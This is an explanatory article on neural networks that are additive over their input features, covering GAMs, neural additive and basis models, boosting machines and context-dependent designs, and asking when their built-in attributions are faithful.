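# Neural networks that are additive over their input features, and whether their built-in attributions can be trusted

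## What it means for a prediction to be a sum over features

An additive predictor is a model whose output is a baseline number plus one contribution from each input feature. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a patient's age or a word in a film review. In linear regression, the most familiar case, each contribution is a fixed coefficient times the feature's value. Researchers have also built additive neural networks, which learn far more complicated contributions. These networks are attractive because they make predictions easier to explain. An ordinary deep network mixes its features through many layers, so finding out how much a patient's age mattered requires a second procedure on the trained network. In an additive network, the number for age is already one of the terms in the prediction. Whether that number can be trusted as an explanation depends on how the network computes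 it.

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features and $y$ for the quantity to predict. The model then has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is the average outcome for inputs like $x$. For a yes-or-no outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, it is the probability of yes. The baseline term $b$ is the same for every input. The contribution $c_i$ is the amount that feature $i$ adds for this one input. The link function $g$ converts the average outcome to the scale on which the terms add up, called the link scale. In a model of house prices, $g$ usually changes nothing, so the contributions are amounts of money. In a yes-or-no classifier, $g$ is normally the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns a probability $p$ into log-odds.

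### Exact in log-odds, not in probability

Suppose a classifier estimates whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. Its baseline is −1.2. For one patient, age contributes +0.7, blood pressure −0.3 and previous admissions +0.9. The total is 0.1 in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.1}) = 0.525$.

Previous admissions add 0.9 to the log-odds whatever the other terms are, but their effect on the probability depends on those terms. This patient's other terms sum to −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.310, so adding 0.9 raises the risk by 0.215. For a patient whose other terms sum to 3, the same contribution raises the probability from 0.9526 to 0.9802, an increase of only 0.028. In both cases, the contribution multiplies the odds by $e^{0.9}$, about 2.46.

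Even for the first patient alone, how much a feature changes the probability depends on the order in which the contributions are added. If previous admissions are added straight after the baseline, they raise the probability from 0.231 to 0.426, a gain of 0.194 instead of 0.215. A bar chart of contributions therefore describes the log-odds exactly but the risk only roughly.

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, give two reasons for adding log-odds rather than probabilities. A sum of probabilities can fall below zero or rise above one, whereas log-odds can take any value. The prior probability of the outcome also enters only as an additive constant on the logit scale. This suits medicine, where the population risk is often established and researchers want to know which factors modify it.

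A model that chooses among several classes needs one total per class, so each $c_i$ becomes a contribution vector with one entry per class: a word in a news article might add 1.1 to "sport", 0.2 to "politics" and −0.5 to "finance". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, allow for such vectors, though for classification they mainly look at the entry for the predicted class. Classifiers usually turn the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between totals, so adding 5 to all three entries would not change any prediction. The word raises the probability of sport relative to politics because 1.1 exceeds 0.2, regardless of the sign of either entry.

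### Generalised additive models

Statisticians used this form well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, credit the additive model to Friedman and Stuetzle (1981). The 1986 paper introduced the generalised additive model, or GAM, by adding a link function, which extended the idea from ordinary regression to yes-or-no outcomes, survival times and other data. Each contribution in a GAM is a function of one feature, called its shape function, and can be plotted as a curve.

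Statisticians turned to additive models because data become sparse as the number of features grows. With one feature, they can estimate the outcome at a point by averaging nearby cases, but with ten, almost no cases are nearby and the average has to include distant ones. Fitting one curve per feature avoids this, because each curve needs cases that are close on only that feature. Hastie and Tibshirani acknowledge that if the true relationship is not additive, the model will be biased however much data is used to fit it. They hope that this bias is much smaller than the bias from averaging distant cases.

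The standard way to fit the curves is backfitting, which works on one feature at a time:

1. Set the baseline to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature. From each observed outcome, subtract the baseline and the current curves of all the other features. The remainder is the partial residual.
3. Smooth the partial residuals against the chosen feature, for instance with a running average, and take the result as that feature's new curve.
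4. Move to the next feature, and keep cycling until the squared error stops falling.

The reason for step 3 is that if the additive model were true and all the other curves were right, the average partial residual at each value of the feature would be the missing curve. The other curves are wrong at the start, so the procedure has to cycle through the features repeatedly. Buja and colleagues showed that this procedure is the Gauss-Seidel method, a classical way of solving linear equations one unknown at a time, and proved that it converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic splines. Yes-or-no outcomes also need an outer loop, because subtracting log-odds from a 0 or a 1 doesn't give a meaningful residual. The loop replaces each outcome with a working value, the current log-odds plus $(y-p)/(p(1-p))$, runs weighted backfitting on those values, and repeats.

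Adding 2 to the age curve and subtracting 2 from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged, so Hastie and Tibshirani require each curve to average zero. A contribution of +0.9 then means 0.9 more than that feature contributes on average. A contribution of zero means the feature contributes its average amount for this patient, though it may still matter a great deal for others.

Their worked example used 306 records of patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model predicted the log-odds of surviving five years from age, year of operation and the number of cancerous lymph nodes. A model with no features had a deviance (a measure of misfit) of 353.7. Fitting straight lines in the three features reduced it to 328.8, and fitting smooth curves reduced it to 308.2. The curves used the equivalent of about eight parameters, compared with four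 for the straight lines.

An earlier hand-built formula for the same data did slightly better, at 302.3 with seven parameters. A GAM can represent the formula's cubic curve in age and logarithm of the node count, but not its product of age and year of operation. Such a product is an interaction, a part of a function that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce. Whether a model has interactions depends on the scale of its output. The hospital classifier above has none in log-odds, but in probability the effect of previous admissions varies with the other features.

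### Scores that add up for any model

Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc attributions, scores that a separate method computes for a finished model, rather than contributions taken from an additive predictor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these attributions with networks that compute the contributions as intermediate steps of the prediction. The difference is easy to miss in the output, because two of the best-known post-hoc methods also report one number per feature and a total that matches the model exactly.

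One of them is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Imagine revealing an input's features one at a time and crediting each feature with the change in output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$ then receives

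$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Defining $v(S)$ is harder, because most models cannot run with features missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the known features, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Another common choice draws the missing features from a reference distribution without regard to the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise, they give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

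The other method is integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, accumulating the gradient of the model's output $f$ on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

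Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the output for this input minus the output at the reference point. For Shapley values, adding the features one at a time in any order takes the value from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, so the changes sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Averaging the changes over all orders preserves this sum. For integrated gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Neither proof depends on the model being additive.

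Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the entire increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line between these points. Shapley values, with absent features set to zero, give each feature one half. The minimum stays at zero until both features are present, so whichever is added second gets the full 1, and the Shapley value averages over the two orders. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

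The minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is not a sum of one function of $x_1$ and another of $x_2$. Any such sum satisfies $f(1,3) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,3)$, but here the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Completeness is a weak property, since even a method that assigned the whole difference to whichever feature came first in the alphabet would satisfy it. Completeness also concerns only one input at a time, while a GAM uses the same curves for every input.

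### Separable and context-dependent contributions

What the additive formula guarantees depends on which features each $c_i$ can use. In a separable model, $c_i$ is a function of $x_i$ alone. Every GAM is separable, and so are neural additive models, which give each feature its own small network (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020, *Neural Additive Models*). The curves of a separable model describe it completely. Changing a feature from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ moves the link-scale output by $c_i(x_i') - c_i(x_i)$, whatever the values of the other features.

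In a context-dependent model, $c_i$ may depend on all of $x$, so each term can contain information from every other feature, although the terms still add up exactly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive this design from a linear model by having a deep network compute new coefficients for each input. They warn that without further constraints, the result is no more interpretable than any other deep network. A context-dependent model can also be close to separable. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) measure this closeness by the share of the variation in each contribution that comes from the feature's own value. This share is 1 for a separable model.

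A toy sentiment classifier shows how a separable model can mishandle negation. Its baseline is 0, absent words contribute nothing, and "good" on its own scores +0.9. For "not good" to score −1.0, as it should, "not" must contribute −1.9, and in a separable model it must contribute the same amount wherever it appears. If "bad" scores −0.9, then "not bad" scores −2.8, far worse than "bad" alone.

A context-dependent model avoids the error by letting the contribution of "good" depend on the words around it. It might split the −1.0 into −0.2 for "not" and −0.8 for "good". Deleting "not" would then raise the score by 1.9, rather than the 0.2 a reader would expect from its contribution, because the contribution of "good" goes back to +0.9.

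### Cost, uniqueness and faithfulness

How much accuracy an additive network loses depends partly on whether it is separable or context-dependent. A separable model loses accuracy because it leaves out interactions between features. That loss may be negligible for a table of patient records but severe for a sentence. A context-dependent model can include those interactions, so any loss of accuracy must come from its particular architecture or training.

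Another question is whether the same predictions allow more than one set of contributions. Context-dependent sums allow many. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ can be written as such a sum by assigning the whole minimum to $x_1$ at every input, or half to each feature, and both versions give the same predictions. Separable models are much more constrained, but their contributions can also fail to be unique. Hastie and Tibshirani noted that when features depend on one another, more than one set of curves can describe the same fitted surface. If a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, the predictions don't determine which column should get the credit.

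The last question is whether the contributions are faithful, meaning that they correctly predict how the model's output changes when someone removes or alters features. Faithful contributions describe the model, so even a perfectly faithful +0.9 for previous admissions would not show that preventing an admission lowers a patient's risk. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. An exact sum does not guarantee faithfulness. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a classifier whose log-odds were a bias plus one contribution per word, but whose word scores still failed to explain the classifier.

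## Networks that give each feature its own function

In the neural additive model (NAM) of Agarwal and colleagues, each shape function is a subnetwork that takes one feature, $x_i$, and outputs its contribution, $c_i(x_i)$. No hidden unit receives more than one feature, so the model cannot represent interactions on the link scale, however large its subnetworks are.

William Potts proposed a forerunner of this design, the generalised additive neural network, in 1999. It had very few hidden units per feature, often just one. A person had to inspect plots of the partial residuals, decide which subnetworks needed more or fewer units, and retrain the model. Agarwal and colleagues removed this manual step by making every subnetwork large from the start and using regularisation (penalties and random deletions during training) to keep the curves simple.

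### Training all the subnetworks at once

Backfitting estimates one curve at a time. A NAM updates every subnetwork at each training step, using backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network affects the error. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability $p$, the error is the cross-entropy, $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the total log-odds is $p-y$. Because the total is a plain sum, every subnetwork gets this same number. The gradient for the weights $\theta_i$ of subnetwork $i$ is

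$$(p-y)\,\frac{\partial c_i(x_i)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The hospital classifier from the previous section gave one patient a risk of 0.525. If that patient returns to hospital, $p-y$ is −0.475, and a small training step raises the contributions of age, blood pressure and previous admissions together. Determining which of the three contributions should have increased requires patients with other combinations of values. If two features always move together, the data contain no patients that could separate their contributions.

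The training objective adds two penalties to the prediction error $\ell$, averaged over the $n$ training cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell^{(j)} + \frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\bigl(x_i^{(j)}\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \lambda_2\,\gamma(\theta).$$

The term with $\lambda_1$ is the output penalty, which pulls each contribution towards zero unless the data support a larger one. It also favours splitting credit evenly between duplicated features. If height appears in both centimetres and inches, contributions of 0.8 and 0 have squares that sum to 0.64, while 0.4 and 0.4 give the same prediction with a sum of 0.32. The term with $\lambda_2$ is weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights.

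Agarwal and colleagues also use two kinds of dropout, which means deleting random parts of the network during training. Ordinary dropout deletes hidden units inside a subnetwork and smooths its curve. Feature dropout deletes whole subnetworks, so that the others have to predict without them. This is meant to spread contributions across correlated features instead of concentrating them in one. However, when Agarwal and colleagues tuned these settings for predictive performance, the selected feature dropout rate was zero on four of five datasets and 0.05 on the other.

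### Fitting sharp jumps

Some shape functions should contain sudden jumps. In the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, the curve relating systolic blood pressure to the risk of death jumps at 175, 200 and 225. Agarwal and colleagues think doctors probably start more aggressive treatment at these levels. The usual hidden unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Networks of ReLUs can represent jumps in principle, but training tends to produce smooth curves.

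To demonstrate the problem, Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset with 100 evenly spaced values of one feature. For each value, they picked a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels. A network with 1,024 ReLUs still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data.

Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which stores the logarithm of its slope. With the output capped at 1, a unit with weight $w$ and threshold $t$ computes

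$$h(x) = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ e^{w}(x-t))\bigr).$$

The output of an ExU unit climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of $e^{-w}$, which is 0.050 for $w=3$ and 0.018 for $w=4$. A small change in the weight therefore makes the step much sharper. In an ordinary unit, the weight would have to rise from about 20 to about 55 for the same effect. The initial ExU weights are centred between 3 and 4, so the curve starts out jagged and regularisation has to smooth it. ExU networks fitted the artificial dataset much better than networks of ordinary units.

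That dataset tests only whether a network can memorise noise, and ReLU networks could also do this when each training step used all the data instead of a small batch. On real data, the tuned models used ExUs for MIMIC-II and credit-card fraud, and ReLUs for credit scores, house prices and reoffending. On MIMIC-II, the two kinds of unit were about equally accurate but the ExU curves were jumpier, so comparing accuracy could not show which jumps were real.

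Later work has mostly favoured ReLUs. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, tried both kinds of subnetwork and found that three layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLUs worked best in most of their experiments. However, Van Ness and Udell (2025), in *dnamite*, still describe many NAM designs as producing overly smooth curves. Their design divides each feature's range into bins, which makes jumps easier to fit.

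### Reading off the contributions

After training, Agarwal and colleagues centre each curve, as in other GAMs, by subtracting its average over the training data. Prediction and attribution are then the same calculation:

```
# once, after training
for each feature i:
    mean[i] = average of net[i](x[i]) over the training data
baseline = bias + sum of all mean[i]

# for each new input x
for each feature i:
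    contribution[i] = net[i](x[i]) - mean[i]
total = baseline + sum of all contribution[i]
prediction = inverse_link(total)
return prediction, baseline, contribution
```

In a classifier, the baseline is now the average predicted log-odds, which differs from the log-odds of the average risk. Two patients with risks of 0.1 and 0.5 have an average risk of 0.3, but their average log-odds correspond to a risk of 0.25.

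The list of contributions explains one prediction. Agarwal and colleagues use a credit-score model to compare two applicants. The high scorer benefited most from an average credit history of 235 months and from using none of the available revolving credit. The low scorer lost most from having 57 credit agreements and from owing 68% of the original amount on instalment loans. Each subnetwork works like a lookup table, so any other applicant with 57 agreements would get the same contribution for that feature.

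A shape plot shows a feature's contribution at each of its values, usually with shading for how much data lies in each region. Agarwal and colleagues train many NAMs on different random splits of the data and draw one faint line for each. Where the lines spread apart, the data do not determine the curve precisely. The ensemble averages its members' outputs before the link function. Because an average of additive models is also additive, the ensemble still has exactly one curve per feature.

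Reading a curve correctly can still require knowing how the data were prepared. The PFratio, a feature in MIMIC-II, measures how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, and the NAM's risk curve for it drops suddenly at 332. Agarwal and colleagues traced the drop to missing measurements, which the dataset records as the average value, 332. Doctors often skip the test for patients whose lungs seem healthy, so a value of 332 usually marks a patient with lower risk. The plot describes the model exactly, but a reader could easily mistake the drop for an effect of lung function on risk.

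To rank features, Van Ness and Udell average the absolute value of each feature's contribution over the training data. This score mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. Suppose a rare diagnosis adds 3 to the log-odds of the 1% of patients who have it. After centring, its contribution is +2.97 for these patients and −0.03 for everyone else, which gives an importance of about 0.06. A feature that adds 0.2 for half the patients and subtracts 0.2 for the rest has an importance of 0.2, so it ranks higher, although the diagnosis changes the prediction far more for patients who have it.

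### Sharing one network across features

Separate subnetworks become expensive when there are many features. A subnetwork with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units has $128 + 4{,}160 + 2{,}080 + 33 = 6{,}401$ parameters, so 1,000 features need about 6.4 million. The neural basis model of Radenovic and colleagues reduces this number by building every curve from the same set of $B$ basis functions:

$$c_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\,h_k(x_i).$$

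A single network with one input and $B$ outputs computes all the basis functions $h_k$. Only the mixing weights $a_{i1},\dots,a_{iB}$ are specific to each feature $i$. The network processes one feature value at a time, so the model is still separable. Sharing the basis functions should work because features in large datasets are often correlated, so their curves may have parts in common.

With 100 basis functions, a shared 64-64-32 network has 9,668 parameters. The mixing weights for 1,000 features add 100,000, bringing the total to about 110,000. Radenovic and colleagues use a larger shared network, with layers of 256, 128 and 128 units.

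| Design, for 1,000 features | Shared parameters | Parameters per feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 64-64-32 networks | 0 | 6,401 | 6.4 million |
| Shared 64-64-32 network, 100 basis functions | 9,668 | 100 | 110,000 |
| Shared 256-128-128 network, 100 basis functions | 62,820 | 100 | 163,000 |

The larger shared network has about as many parameters as the separate subnetworks combined when there are about ten features. It also trains about five times faster on datasets with around a hundred features, even after Radenovic and colleagues had optimised the NAM code. The speed gain is much larger when most features are absent. In a collection of news articles with 146,016 word features, a typical article contains only about 150 of the words. The basis model computes its basis functions for "absent" only once, while a NAM has to run every subnetwork. The basis model processed about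 9,000 articles a second, compared with 23 for the NAM.

Sharing basis functions also makes the curves more repeatable. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 NAMs and 100 neural basis models on Californian house prices, changing only the random seed. The curves' average standard deviation across runs was $99,000 for NAMs and $20,000 for neural basis models, with most of the disagreement where data were sparse. Radenovic and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the basis functions on all the data and fitting only the mixing weights separately for each feature. Repeatable curves can still be wrong, because a shared basis could lead every run to the same mistake.

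*Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) uses fixed basis functions instead of training them. The method takes about 100 cosine waves with preset frequencies and shifts and learns only each feature's weights on those waves, about 100,000 weights for 1,000 features. Training is then ordinary linear or logistic regression, which has a convex objective, so the result does not depend on the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues did not expect the method to be clearly more accurate than NAMs. They argue that a curve in one variable is simple enough that a deep network may have no advantage.

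### Trees instead of networks

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and others developed from 2012 onwards, is a GAM built from decision trees. Training starts with flat curves and cycles through the features. For each one, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. After many rounds, each feature's shape function is the sum of its scaled trees. Because each tree is a step function, EBMs fit jumps without special units.

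Removing only a small fraction of the error at each visit keeps the order of the features from mattering much. Suppose two identical features could each explain an error of 1, and each visit removes a tenth of what remains. The first feature takes 0.1, the second takes 0.09, the first then takes 0.081, and so on. They end with about 0.53 and 0.47. If each visit removed the whole error, the first feature would take all of it.

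An EBM can require millions of trees, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use ensembles of 2 to 100 NAMs. Ordinary trees are also not differentiable, so they cannot easily be part of a larger network trained by backpropagation. NODE-GAM (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2022) replaces them with soft decision trees that gradient descent can train. This allows self-supervised pre-training, in which the model first learns from inputs without outcomes. Chang and colleagues found that pre-training improved accuracy. Both EBMs and NODE-GAM still sum one number per feature, and their shape plots mean the same as in a NAM.

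### From one contribution to a vector

With several classes, each feature needs a separate contribution to each class's total. Radenovic and colleagues compute these contributions by multiplying one curve per feature by a different weight for each class, so that feature $i$ adds $w_{il}\,c_i(x_i)$ to the total for class $l$. This takes little compute, but it forces a feature's curves for all the classes to be scaled or flipped copies of each other. In a model that predicts the dominant tree in a patch of forest, for example, altitude's contribution could not rise steadily for spruce and peak at middle altitudes for pine.

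Agarwal and colleagues have a more flexible design, originally for predicting several outcomes at once. Each feature has several subnetworks, and each outcome uses its own weighted sum of their outputs. For example, one subnetwork for altitude could produce a steady rise and another a peak, and the curves for spruce and pine could combine them with different weights. A reader still needs only one curve per feature and class. Radenovic and colleagues tried five subnetworks per feature instead of one on a forest dataset with seven classes, but judged that the small gain in accuracy did not justify five times as many parameters.

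### Selecting features and pairs

A model with a curve for each of 5,000 features is hard for anyone to read, even though every curve is exact. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, fix the number of curves in advance and let training determine which features they use. Each subnetwork has a vector $v$ of selection weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and receives the weighted average $v\cdot x$ as its input. Training proceeds in three stages:

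1. At first, the selection weights are spread out, so each subnetwork receives a blend of many features.
2. As training continues, a temperature setting falls and concentrates the weights on fewer features.
3. Once the temperature is low enough, each subnetwork keeps only its highest-scoring feature.

The model therefore becomes separable only near the end of training. In the finished model, each term in the sum is the output of one subnetwork applied to its selected feature. The subnetworks' selection weights are independent, so two subnetworks can end up with the same feature. Their outputs must then be added to get that feature's contribution.

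The same mechanism can select pairs of features for two-input subnetworks, which represent pairwise interactions. Each of these subnetworks adds a contribution that belongs to the pair rather than to either feature alone, and a heat map can display it. A dataset with 1,000 features has 499,500 possible pairs, and versions of the NAM and the neural basis model that included every pair ran out of memory beyond 100 features. The selective NAM, with 50 single-feature and 50 pair subnetworks, ran at a good speed on up to 50,000 features.

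### Bins and gates

Van Ness and Udell's Python package dnamite divides each numerical feature into bins holding about the same number of training cases and learns a vector, called an embedding, for each bin. Instead of the raw value, the feature's subnetwork receives a weighted sum of the embeddings for the value's own bin and its neighbours. A neighbour $j$ bins away gets the weight $e^{-j^2/(2\phi)}$. Users can directly control the smoothness of the resulting curve by raising $\phi$ to blend distant bins or lowering it to let adjacent bins differ sharply.

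Missing values get their own bin, so the model can learn a separate contribution for "not measured". This avoids the kind of false drop that appeared in the PFratio curve. In the hospital records Van Ness and Udell use as an example, the measurement of inspired oxygen is missing for 81% of patients.

A gate multiplies each subnetwork's output by a number between 0 and 1, and a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes the gates of less useful features to exactly 0. For each feature, the model adds the gated output for that feature's bin to the sum. A second round of training adds any pairwise terms with the single-feature curves frozen, so those curves do not change.

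For survival times, dnamite outputs a vector with one entry for each of several time points. A logistic function converts each entry into the probability that the event has happened by then. Age, for example, could add little to the log-odds of death within a month but much more to the log-odds within five years. The classical Cox model cannot express this, because it requires the ratio between two patients' hazards (their momentary risks of the event) to stay constant over time.

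### Curves from a pretrained transformer

All the designs so far fit their curves to each new dataset by repeated small corrections. Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *GAMformer*, replace this fitting with one pass through a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer has 50.8 million parameters. Its input is an entire training table, including the outcomes, and its output is a set of shape functions:

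1. Divide each feature into 64 bins and convert every entry of the table into a vector, adding information about the row's outcome.
2. Pass the vectors through 12 layers that combine information across the features of each row and across the rows for each feature.
3. Average the vectors over the rows of each class, leaving one vector per feature and class.
4. Convert each of these into 64 numbers, one per bin.
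5. To predict a new case, look up the number for each feature's bin and add them up.

The model adds up one number per feature, taken from the bin that the feature's value falls in. When there are several classes, each bin holds a vector instead. The formula has no separate baseline term, but centring the curves would produce one. The transformer uses every feature to estimate the age curve, but the finished model is still separable because a new patient's age contribution depends only on their age bin.

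The transformer learns to do this from artificial data. Mueller and colleagues generate tables from random causal graphs and random smooth functions, and split each table into two parts. The transformer produces curves from one part and is trained to reduce their error on the other. After that, it needs no further training or tuning for a real table. Mueller and colleagues considered having it output the weights of a NAM but chose bins because bins represent sudden jumps more naturally. The drawback is that all values within a bin get the same contribution. With 10,000 patients, each bin holds about 156, and a bin at the extremes of a feature may cover a wide range of values.

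The curves also depend on the tables used in pre-training. In the original 2024 version, these had at most 500 rows, and Mueller and colleagues reported that it was difficult to improve predictions once a real dataset had more than about 1,000 rows. The computation needed to estimate the curves grows with the square of the number of rows and of features. A revised version from February 2026 raised the number of features in pre-training from 10 to 100.

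### Additive models for linked data

In some datasets, the cases are linked, so a prediction about one case can draw on the features of others. A hypergraph represents the cases as nodes and the links as hyperedges, each of which can join any number of nodes. For example, a chemical reaction can be a hyperedge that joins all the molecules taking part in it. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the NAM to hypergraphs.

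To classify a hyperedge, their model first gives it features of its own, such as changes in the numbers of certain chemical groups during a reaction. A separate subnetwork turns each feature into a response. The model then adds up the responses of the target hyperedge and every hyperedge connected to it, directly or through a chain of overlaps. Each term in the sum is the response for one feature of one hyperedge, multiplied by a learned weight for the feature and another that depends on that hyperedge's distance from the target. The distance weights depend only on the links, so for a fixed hypergraph, changing one feature's value changes only that feature's terms.

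The version that classifies nodes is harder to interpret. To predict the class of node $u$, it adds up terms of the form

$$\beta_s\,w_i\,a^{(s)}_{uv}\,r_i(x_{v,i}),$$

where $r_i(x_{v,i})$ is the response to feature $i$ of a nearby node $v$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. The weight $a^{(s)}_{uv}$ measures how much node $v$ matters to node $u$. The index $s$ is the number of nodes that two hyperedges must share to count as adjacent, and $\beta_s$ weights the results for each such threshold. With several classes, the response is a vector. If a neighbour's response is 2.0, its feature weight 0.3 and its neighbour weight 0.5, and only one threshold is in use, the term adds 0.3 to the total. Adding up the terms for one feature over all neighbours and thresholds gives that feature's contribution, and adding them up for one neighbour gives that neighbour's influence.

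A small attention network computes $a^{(s)}_{uv}$ from the node representations. Feng and colleagues store these weights after training and reuse them for every prediction, which they say preserves strict additivity. With stored weights, changing one feature of node $v$ affects only the terms for that feature. If the attention network ran again after the change, the weights could shift, which would also change the terms for every other feature they multiply. The terms would still add up exactly, but each feature's contribution would depend on the values of other features.

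## Networks whose contributions depend on the whole input

Every model has an exact decomposition into contributions, even an ordinary deep network. Take any output $f(x)$, choose a baseline $b$ and any weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ that sum to 1, and define

$$c_i(x) = w_i\,\bigl(f(x) - b\bigr).$$

The contributions then add up to $f(x) - b$ for every input. In the hospital example, one patient's total was 0.1 in log-odds and the baseline was −1.2, which leaves 1.3 to distribute. Equal weights give age, blood pressure and previous admissions 0.43 each. A weight of 1 on blood pressure gives it the entire 1.3, even if the network ignores blood pressure.

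Context-dependent contributions may add up exactly to the model's output, but this is therefore no evidence that they explain anything. The model needs a further restriction, and its contributions are only as informative as that restriction makes them.

### Coefficients that match the gradient

In their self-explaining networks, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola keep the formula of linear regression but let a deep network compute the coefficients:

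$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i(x)\,x_i.$$

The contribution of feature $i$ is $\theta_i(x)\,x_i$. This formula alone barely restricts which functions the network can represent. Wherever $x_1$ is not zero, setting $\theta_1(x) = (f(x)-b)/x_1$ and all other coefficients to zero reproduces any function $f$.

The restriction comes from a stability penalty, which discourages the coefficients from changing between nearby inputs. Differentiating the formula shows what a small change in feature $j$ does to the output:

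$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \theta_j(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\,\frac{\partial \theta_i(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

In a linear model, the coefficients are constant, so the derivative of the output with respect to feature $j$ is just $\theta_j$. The penalty is the size of the difference between the gradient of $f$ and the coefficients, $\lVert \nabla f(x) - \theta(x) \rVert$. When it is close to zero, a small change in a feature changes the output by about the coefficient times that change, as a reader would expect.

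A network cannot fit some functions exactly while also satisfying the penalty. For example, the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, but using these values as coefficients gives $2x_1x_2$, twice the correct output. When the data contain such an interaction, training must therefore give up some accuracy or some stability.

Even when the penalty is zero, the contributions may also fail to predict the effect of large changes to the input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, the coefficients $(1, 0)$ match the gradient and give the correct output. The contributions are then 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as with integrated gradients, but setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

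### Several candidate contributions per feature

The Neural Additive Experts of Xiong and colleagues restrict the range of each contribution. Every feature has several small networks, called experts, which each propose a contribution from that feature's value alone. A gate, which takes all the features as input, decides how to mix the proposals:

1. An encoder $E_i$ turns the value of feature $i$ into a vector of 128 numbers.
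2. Each of the feature's $K$ experts turns this vector into a candidate contribution $o_{ik}$. The main experiments use four experts per feature, each a single linear layer.
3. The gate scores the experts of feature $i$ with $\varphi_i = \mu_i + \sum_j A_{ji}^{\top}E_j(x_j)$, where $\mu_i$ is a learned constant and $A_{ji}$ is a learned matrix for the influence of feature $j$ on feature $i$.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $r_{ik}$, which are positive and sum to 1.
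5. The contribution is the weighted average $c_i(x) = \sum_k r_{ik}\,o_{ik}$.

This design can handle the negation that the separable sentiment classifier could not. Suppose "good" has two experts, with outputs of +1 and −1. When "not" is absent, the gate gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so "good" contributes +0.9. When "not" is present, the weights change to 0.1 and 0.9, and the contribution becomes −0.8, as in the earlier example.

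A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the values it combines, so the contribution of "good" stays between −1 and +1 in any text, including texts unlike the training data. A shape plot shows a band rather than a single curve. The band runs from the lowest to the highest expert output at each feature value, and points mark the contributions that occur in the data.

In a model of California house prices, the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119, and most points lie near its lower edge. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues kept only the parts of the gate that connect longitude and latitude. In the resulting map, coastal places in this range add to the price, while other places at the same longitudes can reduce it.

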